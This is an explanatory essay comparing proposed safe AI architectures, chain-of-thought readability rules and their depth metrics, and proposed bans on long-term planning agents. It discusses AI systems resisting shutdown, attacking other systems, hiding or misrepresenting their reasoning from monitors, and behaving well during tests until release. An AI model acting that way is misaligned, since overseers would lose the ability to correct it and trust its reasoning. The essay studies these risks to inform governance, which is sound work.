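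AMI Labs' research centres on JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture. A video model that tries to predict every pixel wastes computation on details nobody could predict, such as the movement of individual leaves. JEPA instead trains one network to produce a simplified description of a scene and another to predict how that description will change. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study in late October which found that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If the finding holds, it supports LeCun's view of how machines should learn, but the study doesn't test whether a planner keeps to its guardrails, and AMI Labs appears not to have published such a test.

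### Wrong predictions and wrong guardrails

Suppose the child is behind the sofa and the world model fails to predict that she will run out. The guardrail then adds nothing to the cost of the direct route, which is 2 compared with 5 for the detour, so the robot walks into her with the soup even though the guardrail worked as written. Searching through more plans can make this problem worse, as with the agent Bengio hopes to build, because the search finds more plans whose danger the model overlooks.

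JEPA might also discard information that guardrails need, because it leaves out what it can't predict, just as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the individual molecules. LeCun says animate things are much harder to predict than inanimate ones, but a guardrail depends on information about where people are and what they might do. Designers could train the system to keep this information, but they would have to know in advance which details matter for safety.

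LeCun expects future systems to estimate how reliable their own predictions are. A guardrail could then add a penalty when the outcome is uncertain and a person is nearby. But in the same conversation, he says that a system should try actions with uncertain outcomes so that it can learn, as babies do when they throw toys from a highchair. He was talking about curiosity rather than safety, but a planner would need some way to tell harmless experiments from harmful ones.

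The guardrails themselves can also be wrong. A rule about keeping hot liquid a metre from people would let the robot put the soup on the edge of the table just before the child arrives. Users can't talk the system out of an immutable guardrail, which is an advantage over fine-tuning, but the system can't correct a bad one either, so engineers have to. Russell's off-switch argument then applies, because a planner that is certain of its objectives has a reason to stop people from changing them, unless another guardrail forbids this. That guardrail would have to cover every way around the switch, including ones its designers hadn't thought of.

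LeCun's comments on the attack on Hugging Face illustrate how much an agent's safety depends on its guardrails. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. If he is right, the agents attacked because they were faithfully pursuing a goal, and a planner with the same goal and no guardrail against hacking might have done the same.

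His design is most convincing for machines whose dangers are easy to measure. An engineer can limit a factory arm's speed and force, set a minimum distance from people, and test the world model in the one building where the arm works. Nobody has a comparable list of measurements for a general agent that can write software, send messages and hire people.

### Goertzel's decentralised network

In the 2026 post *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Ben Goertzel calls a different architecture "the strongest available bet" against catastrophe. His Hyperon system combines neural networks with logical reasoning and a process that evolves small programs. He plans to run it on ASI Chain, a blockchain-based network of ordinary computers with no central owner.

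Goertzel argues that Hyperon would be easier to inspect than a transformer, whose goals people have to infer from its behaviour. With Hyperon, people could read its chains of logical inference, query its store of knowledge and examine the programs it evolves. He also thinks Hyperon would be hard to steal, because a copy of the code would lack the shared knowledge and cooperation of the rest of the network, and would fall further behind as the network grew. He expects a network with many participants to serve broader interests than a company or a government.

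He acknowledges that a breakaway copy might need to be better at only one thing, such as designing a pathogen, to do enormous damage. He also acknowledges that a state might rebuild much of the network's advantage for itself, and that rich participants might take over its governance. The claim about inspection also needs evidence at scale, because Hyperon contains neural networks too, and a person who can read any single inference may still be unable to follow millions of them.

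Goertzel's plan would also make architecture requirements very hard to enforce. He expects that AGI won't need giant data centres, so governments will have no obvious place to monitor or stop it. If he is right, they couldn't require everyone to use Hyperon either, so it would have to win without a mandate, as he hopes it will.

### Safe designs that exclude one another

Each of these proposals would rule out at least one of the others if a government made it compulsory:

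| Proponent | What is supposed to make the system safe | A rival that would break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Ordinary code with a safety proof | Bengio's Predictor, a huge neural network |
| Bengio, in his original proposal | No goals | LeCun's planner, which always has a goal |
| Russell | Uncertainty about what people want | LeCun's planner, whose objectives are fixed |
| LeCun | Fixed objectives and guardrails | Bengio's Predictor, which has no objective in the world |
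| Goertzel | Inspectable reasoning on a network nobody owns | Any system that one company or state controls |

The disagreement counts against anyone who says that only one design will do, since at most one such claim can be true. It doesn't show that all these designs are unsafe, because aircraft designers disagree too, and many different aircraft fly safely. But it does make a law harder to justify. Aircraft regulators can look at flight records, whereas nobody has built any of these systems at the scale of AGI, so a legislator who picked one would be relying on theory that other leading researchers reject. A rule requiring readable reasoning would also conflict with LeCun's proposal, in which machines search for plans in abstract internal representations and not in language.

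At least on agents, Bengio and LeCun are closer than "the exact opposite" suggests. LeCun's planner and the agent Bengio now hopes to build on his Predictor would both check a plan's predicted consequences against goals and limits that people have written down. They still differ over how to train the part that makes the predictions, which in both designs has to recognise a dangerous plan before the agent carries it out.

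## Requiring AI to reason in readable text

Making a system write its plan in ordinary language is a simpler safeguard than predicting the plan's consequences. A person or another program can then read the plan before the system acts. The safeguard doesn't restrict the system's goals, and it relies on today's language models being unable to reason at length without writing.

### Why a transformer has to write

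A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it converts the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them up through a stack of layers. A layer can also use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, so information moves up the stack and forward along the text. Information returns to the bottom only as the finished token, which joins the text for the next pass.

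Suppose a model has 60 layers and needs two of them to look up a fact. Finding the birthplace of the teacher of an opera's composer takes three lookups in a row, which the model can do before writing anything. A chain of 40 lookups would need 80 layers. The model can do many unrelated lookups at once, but each lookup in a chain depends on the one before, so it runs out of layers after the 30th. It then has to write down what it has found and continue from there.

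Sheffield and colleagues expect many of the most worrying tasks to need long chains of this kind. A system plotting to escape its developers' control, for example, would probably have to develop a strategy, look for problems with it and revise it. If the system is a standard transformer, much of that work has to go through the text it writes.

Text carries far less information than the network's internal state, though. Gemma 3 1B, a small, openly released Google model, chooses each token from a list of 262,144, so a token carries at most 18 bits. Inside the network, the same position holds 1,152 16-bit numbers, or 18,432 bits, about a thousand times as much. Developers would like to stop discarding the rest of this information. *Reflections on Neuralese* describes an experiment in which a small model could pass these numbers on directly instead of turning them into words. It performed roughly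 as well with between a third and a tenth as many reasoning steps.

### Designs that remove the limit

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers that it updates at every token and carries to the next. Information can therefore move from token to token without using up a layer, so a text of 100,000 tokens allows a chain of at least 100,000 hidden steps. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes each token, which multiplies the length of the chain by the number of loops.

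In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds the numbers from its last layer back into its first layer in place of a token. Meta's COCONUT method works this way. After 1,000 of these steps, the chain of hidden computation is 1,000 times as long as in a single pass through the model.

Opaque memory removes the limit. A model could store internal numbers after one conversation, then read them during the next, work on them and store them again. The chain behind any stored item could keep growing for as long as people used the model.

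### Opaque serial depth

Engineers can reasonably disagree about what counts as a layer, and some layers do much more than others, so counting layers is an unreliable way to compare these designs. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, uses a better measure from complexity theory. It breaks a network's computation into simple operations, each taking at most two numbers, and finds the longest chain of them between one readable step and the next.

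Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and changes the result to zero if it is negative (one step). The four units work at the same time, so the layer adds 2.
- In the second layer, each unit multiplies four inputs by weights (one step), adds up the four products (two steps) and again changes a negative result to zero (one step). This layer adds 4.
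- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (one step) and adds them up (two steps), which adds 3.

The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding four numbers takes two steps because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two results. It can add 1,024 numbers in ten steps and about a million in twenty, so making a network wider or giving it more text adds very little depth.

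The same method gives these upper limits for the Gemma 3 models, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Formula | Limit at the longest text the model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log<sub>2</sub> *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log<sub>2</sub> *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log<sub>2</sub> *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log<sub>2</sub> *T* | 11,662 |

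Doubling the length of the text adds 8 steps to the smallest model and 20 to the largest.

Other designs grow very differently. Suppose a network has *L* = 50 layers, handles *T* = 131,072 tokens and represents each token with *D* = 4,096 numbers, and that the version with a latent chain of thought takes *K* = 10,000 hidden steps. The formulas describe only how depth grows, so the examples leave out constant factors:

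| Design | Depth grows in proportion to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | 1,450 |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | 1.6 million |
| Latent chain of thought | *L* × *K* × (log *T* + log *D*) | 14.5 million |
| Opaque memory | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | Unbounded |

Some recurrent designs are much shallower than the second row suggests. Mamba normally passes hidden numbers from token to token, but engineers can rearrange its calculations so that most of them happen in parallel. Depth is measured on the shallowest arrangement, so Sheffield and colleagues count Mamba as only moderately deeper than a transformer. The arrangement must also be a reasonable size, because otherwise any network could be replaced by a giant table listing the answer to every possible input and would count as shallow.

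### An upper limit, not a measure of reasoning

Nobody knows how to find the best arrangement for a large network, so all the published figures are upper limits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B by hand, while their automatic calculator gave 5,728 in a few seconds. Sheffield and colleagues got the limit down to 1,954 by allowing slightly more powerful operations and combining more of them. They also give a rule of thumb for standard transformers,

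*L* × (4 log<sub>2</sub> *D* + log<sub>2</sub> *T* + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, this comes to 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976.

Different methods of calculating depth give different figures for the same model, so a legal limit of 5,000, for example, would mean little unless the law also fixed the method. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a company with a secret architecture report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated the same way.

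Even an exact figure would measure only how long a hidden chain could be, not whether the model uses it for anything interesting. About 12,200 of the steps counted for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, come from an operation that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers. The operation has no learned parameters, so it can't carry out dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest that companies could justify exceptions for such cases.

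A model's broad design category does not reliably indicate its depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, and suggested that such models are shallower than ordinary ones. But their example had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while the Gemma 3 model they compared it with had 48 layers and a text of 128,000 tokens. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) later calculated a depth of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and only 13,750 for a larger ordinary version.

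### Which steps people can read

The result depends most of all on which steps count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have no formal definition, but they suggest testing whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning by looking at the step, or asking what training optimised the step for. A chain of thought starts out as an imitation of human writing, so its words should keep roughly their usual meanings. Reinforcement learning weakens this argument because it rewards any text that leads to a right answer, whether or not people can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think reinforcement learning has so far had less influence than imitation, but that much more of it could change that.

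Researchers can test whether a model relies only on what a human reader would understand from its chain of thought by rewording the text and seeing whether the model still does as well. If it does much worse, it may have been relying on something else, although unfamiliar wording can also cause a drop.

The depth of Google's DiffusionGemma depends heavily on what counts as readable. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing from left to right. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the likely tokens. Its depth is 608,016 if nobody can read the blends, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, but only 23,571, or 1.1 times, if people can read them.

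Engels and colleagues tested this by removing from each blend every token with a probability below 3%. DiffusionGemma did just as well on tests of coding, maths and science, so it wasn't relying on what they removed. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final text at or near the same position. Monitors could also learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's output as from Gemma 4's. This is good evidence that the smaller figure is fairer for this model.

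Someone who reads each step still can't always tell how the model got from one to the next. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". Someone reading only the finished text wouldn't see the digit the calculation depended on.

Sheffield and colleagues would use the larger figure. Their version of the measure counts a step as readable only if it meets three conditions:

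- The model learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- It contains only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few with simple assigned meanings, such as a marker for the end of a text.
- Developers have not changed the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.

DiffusionGemma's blends don't satisfy the rule because they aren't tokens. The rule depends on how developers made a step, not on whether researchers can later decode it, so a company can work out a model's depth before paying to train it. Sheffield and colleagues also doubt that decoding will keep working on larger models.

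The drawback of this measure is that a chain of thought can score low, and so count as readable, even if reinforcement learning turns it into gibberish. The measure's proposers accept this because they know of no way to predict before training whether the text will stay legible. They also worry that requiring clean English would lead companies to train for it directly, which could make the text less honest.

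### What developers have advised

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum advised preferring architectures that need a chain of thought, which is much weaker than the ban on latent reasoning that some people want. Its example is a company turning down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but much harder to read. The Forum also says other considerations may override the advice. One is process supervision, which means scoring the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its answer. This might improve safety even if it made the chain of thought less reliable as evidence.

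The Forum also asks developers not to train the chain of thought to look nice. It declines to recommend publishing the chain of thought, because companies might then tidy it up for the public. It acknowledges that monitoring the text will miss any harm a model can cause without complex reasoning.

### What GPT-6 Astra can do without writing

That gap now looks larger than it did in January. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do a much wider range of tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could, including some that require an immediate number, where the model can't write its working in the answer either. According to the card, tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can do this way may have grown about tenfold.

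*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning, based on how long the same tasks take people. Under this condition, Astra can do about half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, while GPT-5.5 can do about half of those that take about 3 minutes. In a study using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

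The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 31 sets of short-answer tasks. With too few hard tasks left, the usual calculation gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This brought the figure down to 19 minutes, while leaving out the sets that were too easy gave 9 minutes. The scores themselves don't depend on these choices, and they rose much more on some tasks than on others:

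| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about cause and effect | 44% | 100% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

It isn't publicly known how much of this comes from Astra's architecture. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain a related change, Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought, but the system card doesn't rule out architecture as a cause of the new abilities. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed significantly. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said Astra is less than twice as deep as GPT-4, but the models in between may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors.

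In either case, a rule limiting models to twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed Astra. A depth limit strict enough to exclude latent chains of thought can still allow a large increase in how much reasoning a model does without writing it out, perhaps because better training makes fuller use of the same layers.

Astra's chain of thought is also less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that it contained less evidence of misbehaviour, mostly because it was shorter and often left out what a monitor needed. The difference narrowed when Astra wrote more. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but those that saw everything generally did worse. OpenAI released Astra because other tests showed it to be better aligned than Sol. The company says it won't let chains of thought become less informative beyond some limit unless it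 has new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

### Whether the text shows the real reasoning

The argument from depth shows that long reasoning has to pass through the text, but people may not understand it there. A model could also write a plausible justification for an answer it reached in some other way. OpenAI's testers altered certain medical questions in ways that changed Astra's answers, but its written reasoning justified those answers on apparently unrelated grounds.

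This problem should be worst when the model can solve a task without writing out its reasoning. When it can't, the text has to contain something useful, and experiments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite found that models then struggle to hide their purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can hide its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. These findings are about current models, and theoretical work suggests that a transformer could learn to hide its reasoning this way without being detected.

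Text can also help a model without containing any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition maths problem raised Astra's score by about 12 percentage points. The numbers give no information about the problem, but each one gives the network another position at which to calculate. Opaque serial depth hardly reflects this gain, because the extra work happens in parallel rather than in a longer chain. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking the total amount of hidden computation, which would grow enormously if many agents began exchanging internal numbers.

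### Hidden reasoning in ordinary models

Even if companies never adopt latent reasoning, their models will do more without writing as they grow. The increase in depth should be slow. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use. Companies usually increase that number with the square root of training computation, so depth should grow with the eighth root. If computation keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will grow by a factor of

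5<sup>1/8</sup> ≈ 1.22

a year and double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 on Sheffield and colleagues' measure, and a change to latent reasoning could take a model far past this at once.

However, models' ability without a chain of thought is growing faster than their depth. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, write that this ability had for years grown about half as fast as ability with a chain of thought, until Astra broke the trend. If this ability keeps growing, requiring readable reasoning will reveal less and less, even if every company complies.

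A commenter on the Astra estimate argued that four minutes of hidden thought is enough for a model to consider escaping and choose a harmless-looking first step. That seems right, but in a standard transformer, many short bursts of hidden thought don't add up to one long one, because results from the top layers in one burst can reach the bottom layers in the next only through the text. A model might form the same simple intention again at every token without writing it down, but a plan that needs hours of revision would still have to go through the text. The requirement therefore protects against less than it did a year ago, though a model with opaque memory could keep even long plans out of the text.

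### Reading latent reasoning directly

The requirement would be unnecessary if researchers could read latent reasoning as easily as text. The DiffusionGemma study is the most encouraging evidence that they might be able to, but Engels and colleagues warn against expecting the same of other models. DiffusionGemma's design keeps its internal numbers close to the ones that represent ordinary tokens, and a different design or a lot of reinforcement learning could change that.

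*Reflections on Neuralese* explains why latent reasoning is difficult to translate into readable text. Latent reasoning is useful because it carries information that tokens would lose, so converting it into the nearest tokens discards the most important part. There are also no parallel texts from which to learn a translation. Researchers have instead trained translators to infer what situation produced a message. But if a user asks two models for secure code, and one intends to write it honestly while the other intends to deceive the user, such a translator could give the same translation for both because they are responding to the same request.

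Watts and Sokol propose designing models so that monitors don't depend on the model's written reasoning. Their model would have separate modules for dangerous subjects, such as virology and hacking, and for skills such as deception and long-term planning. A monitor would record which modules the model used for each token. It might ignore the virology module alone but raise an alarm if the virology and deception modules were active together. A model could leave a thought out of its chain of thought, but designing a virus without using the only module that contains knowledge of virology would be harder.

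This would also be an architecture requirement, but for readable activity instead of readable text. It would work only if the knowledge stayed where developers put it, and Watts and Sokol acknowledge that some may leak into other modules. They describe experiments that could test the design but have not yet run them.

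## Banning dangerous classes of system instead of approving safe ones

The proposals so far all start from a design that somebody considers safe. A government could instead ban the systems it considers too dangerous and leave everything else legal. This would avoid a choice between Bengio's design and LeCun's, but the government would have to define the banned systems clearly enough for an inspector to recognise one.

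### Who has to prove what

If a law lists permitted designs, a developer must show that a system matches the list, and somebody must first have shown that the listed designs are safe. Under a law that lists forbidden classes, the regulator must show that a system belongs to one of them. The people who write such a law need to show only that nobody yet knows how to make a class safe, which is much easier than finding a safe design. But a forbidden list lets through dangerous designs that nobody thought of, whereas the mistake a permitted list makes is to block safe designs that nobody has examined.

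The main proposals combine banning with approval. They forbid or penalise a class of system but allow exceptions, which a developer generally has to justify.

### Agents that plan over long horizons

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Russell proposed a ban of this kind in the 2024 *Science* article "Regulating advanced artificial agents". CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, published a summary of the same title that year. It quotes their main demand, that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents).

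A long-term planning agent (LTPA) is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it predicts will better serve a given goal over a long period. In a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said the central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to pursue long-term goals.

Cohen argues that a very advanced agent of this kind will be extremely good at maximising its reward, and that maximising reward over a long period means removing anything that might interrupt it, including people who could switch the agent off. The full argument assumes that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do, that it considers seizing control of the mechanism that delivers its reward, and that a takeover is possible. Cohen accepts that some long-term planners would be "not only benign but magnificent", but he wants to ban the whole class because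 nobody knows how to build the good ones.

An agent that pursues only near-term reward would fall outside the definition. Cohen has designed one that works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens. The person leaves by pressing a button that ends the episode, so nothing that happens outside can affect the agent's reward. Cohen admits that this setup would be inconvenient for many businesses, because the agent couldn't interact quickly with the rest of the economy.

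The ban doesn't rely on testing because, in Cohen's view, no valid test is safe. To find out whether an agent would escape, testers have to give it a real chance, and it might succeed. They could give it a fake chance, but an agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until its release. Cohen said that fake chances might work for years, and in hundreds of papers, and then fail with the first agent that recognises them. This is a strong objection to tests of behaviour. It applies less to methods that read a network's internals, which don't need to give the agent a chance to escape, though nobody can yet rely on those methods to rule out a plan to do so.

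To enforce the ban, legislators would write the definition into law. Regulators would then list the capabilities an agent would need to escape human control and estimate what resources and training could produce them. Osogami (2025), in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, quotes a rule that counts a system as "dangerously capable" if its developers trained it with enough resources that it might have those capabilities. Under this rule, a regulator would not have to prove that a particular agent could escape.

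Cohen suggested the amount of computing used in training as a rough measure but did not settle on a number. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because a perfect imitation of a person is no more competent than that person. He would also control access to the necessary hardware and use export controls or treaties to cover other countries.

### High autonomy, generality and intelligence together

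Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, defines the dangerous class by three properties. Autonomy is how independently a system acts, generality is the range of tasks it can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. He thinks the worst risks come from systems that have a lot of all three, and he would keep what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one. AlphaGo, for example, played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adopts his diagram of these properties and gives the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. The car would be autonomous and intelligent, but the risk of losing control of it would be negligible because it could only drive.

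*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, sets out the rules. Aguirre wants definitions of prohibited systems to be as crisp as possible, so he bases the prohibition on computation and aims it mainly at superintelligence. No AI output could depend on more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations in total, and no system could run faster than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The first limit is about 50 times the estimated computation used to train GPT-4. The second is roughly the full speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By Aguirre's earlier estimate, a model like GPT-4 needs at most 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second to keep up with a person's reading and writing, so the cap would allow at least 10,000 times that speed.

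Aguirre acknowledges that these caps are too loose to stop AGI, so for AGI he relies first on liability. Anyone who creates or hosts a system with all three properties would be liable for the harm it does, even if they were not at fault, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer would face only ordinary liability if it showed that the system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it comes with sufficient guarantees of safety and control. Judges could also halt dangerous work. Licensing would follow, and at the highest tier developers would need quantitative safety guarantees before building.

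Aguirre expects that companies facing this much liability would choose not to build AGI until they could control it. That depends on their expecting to be sued, and a company that thinks its system is safe may not be deterred. Compensation is also no use after a catastrophe that nobody survives. He agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks, but proposes it first because legislators could introduce it faster than a full licensing system.

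Aguirre's claim that most of the benefits would remain depends on how much people can do with tools. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he argues that physics and medicine already have researchers, and that better tools would speed up their work without replacing them. Narrow systems already exceed people at some kinds of scientific prediction. Developers could also combine several limited components into a more capable system that people can follow and control. Aguirre concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer, which he considers a real drawback. He replies that humanity can build AGI later if it proves necessary, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent. This is reasonable for humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help patients who die during the delay.

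### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote for MIRI's technical governance team, mostly ignores what kind of system a developer is building. It includes the text of a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would set these limits on training:

| Computing used in training | Rule |
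|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup> for further training of an existing model | Forbidden |

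The ban starts at a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and would have applied to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. People could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, so a forbidden run on a legal private cluster would be very slow.

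Scher and colleagues restrict inputs because they think there is no safe design to approve. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI. They would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training, and after training the dangerous system already exists. Governments would then have to control how people use it as well as how they train new systems. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the draft, similarly argues that it would cost far less to avoid training dangerous models than to contain them. The amount of computing used to train a system is a poor measure of its danger, but inspectors can measure it in advance.

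A limit on computing alone would not stay effective, because better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. One invention can also bring several years' progress at once. The transformer cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth at that rate. A method unrelated to deep learning might need much less computing still. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances general AI capabilities or makes the limits harder to verify, such as work on training a model across many scattered computers.

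The draft also contains a list of approved methods for medium-sized training runs, including architectures and training algorithms. Inspectors would use the list partly to detect secret research, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had been breaking the ban. A method could be on the list without anyone having shown it to be safe. These rules could hinder safer designs. LawZero, for example, would need approval for its new training methods before it could train a medium-sized Scientist AI, and an exemption to train a large one.

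The treaty places a heavy burden of proof on developers. Anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The technical body could exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and other work it considered safe, but the United States or China could veto its decision.

### Three hard cases

Each proposal works well on the systems its supporters had in mind. Other systems are harder to classify:

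| System | Ban on long-term planners | Aguirre's rules | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent that works for days | Forbidden if days count as "long" and it might be able to escape | Strictest liability, unless its developer can limit one of the three properties | An existing one stays legal, but training a larger successor is forbidden |
| A narrow, superhuman biology model | Allowed | Lighter liability, but probably stricter licensing if it covers virology | Allowed without oversight if small |
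| A predictor inside an automated loop | The predictor may be legal and the loop illegal | The loop removes the exemption for passive systems | The training limits don't cover the loop |

Whether Cohen's definition covers a coding agent depends on what counts as "long" and on how developers trained the agent. In 2024 he described chatbots as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones that owed most of their ability to imitating human text. The more reinforcement learning a company adds, the harder it is to claim an exemption for imitation. The capability test may also be easy to meet, since agents from an OpenAI test have already attacked another company's systems. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points to years of exponential growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete alone. A legal threshold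 of a week's work might exclude today's agents but cover next year's.

Code can send messages, move money and control machines, so a company would have a weak argument if it told Aguirre's regulator that its agent is narrow because it only writes code. The company would do better to limit the agent's autonomy by requiring a person to approve important steps, although customers would then have less reason to buy an agent that works for days.

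Osogami would regulate how long an agent acts on its own. In the simplest version, if experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions have very low risk, regulators could allow 100. They could count actions without understanding the agent's goals or surroundings. But a single action can start a program that runs for a month, so the law would have to define "action" carefully. Osogami also warns that an agent might behave well until a chosen date, in which case 99 harmless actions would be little evidence that the next one is safe.

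Suppose a model predicts better than any scientist how changes to a virus affect its spread, but makes no plans and answers only when asked. It isn't a long-term planning agent and lacks two of Aguirre's three properties, yet someone could use it to design a weapon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that systems well short of general intelligence could be dangerous in biology. Aguirre makes an exception here, writing that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. He also wants strong limits on which powerful models companies may release to the public.

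The MIRI draft would allow the model without any oversight if training took fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and its exemption for medical technology might cover one that took more. All three proposals are mainly about losing control of AI. A government worried about biological weapons would need a separate rule based on the information a model contains or what it can do, whatever its design.

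Cohen's definition covers any algorithm that produces and ranks long-term plans, so a loop that uses a predictor to choose such plans and carry them out could be illegal even if the predictor isn't. The programmer who wrote the loop would then be the offender. That programmer might be one of millions of customers, and the loop might be only a page of code. Hardware controls would help only if the loop needed an unusual amount of computing power.

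Aguirre's rules handle this case better. They place liability on those who create or host a model, not on its end users, so the developer would have a reason to stop customers from building dangerous loops. This works when customers reach the model over the internet, but not when they can download its weights.

The MIRI draft defines training as a process that changes a model's parameters, so it doesn't cover the loop, which leaves them unchanged. Osogami objects to all limits on training because much of an agent's ability to plan can come from computing done while it runs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan depends on large training runs remaining necessary, but say it would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. A coding agent or predictor that was already dangerous would remain available under the training limits.

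### Vague boundaries and existing products

The important words in the planning-agent definition are all vague. Cohen admits that a ban would stop some harmless systems, and says regulators can't wait until they know exactly where the danger begins. But companies need to know whether a system will be legal before they spend billions of dollars training it. Courts also apply vague categories, such as whether a killer intended to kill, but they do so after the act.

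Numerical limits avoid much of this problem. Scher and colleagues compare theirs to a 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left less room for argument than a ban on "large" explosions would have. Their proposed ban on research is less precise. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI's governance team, examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban but leaves open which research it should cover. The general difficulty of writing rules about design applies here too.

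Another objection is that companies already sell agents that plan. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) quotes the proposed ban on long-term planners as a warning to take seriously, but only advises developers to be very cautious. Cohen could reply that his ban applies only to agents that might be capable of escaping, so many products would stay legal, but this reply becomes weaker as products improve.

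Scher and colleagues point out that governments have agreed to limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But those ships belonged to a few governments, while businesses around the world depend on AI agents, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. The MIRI draft therefore leaves existing models in use. This makes the proposed treaty easier to agree to, but its safety depends on governments acting before anyone releases a model that is too dangerous.

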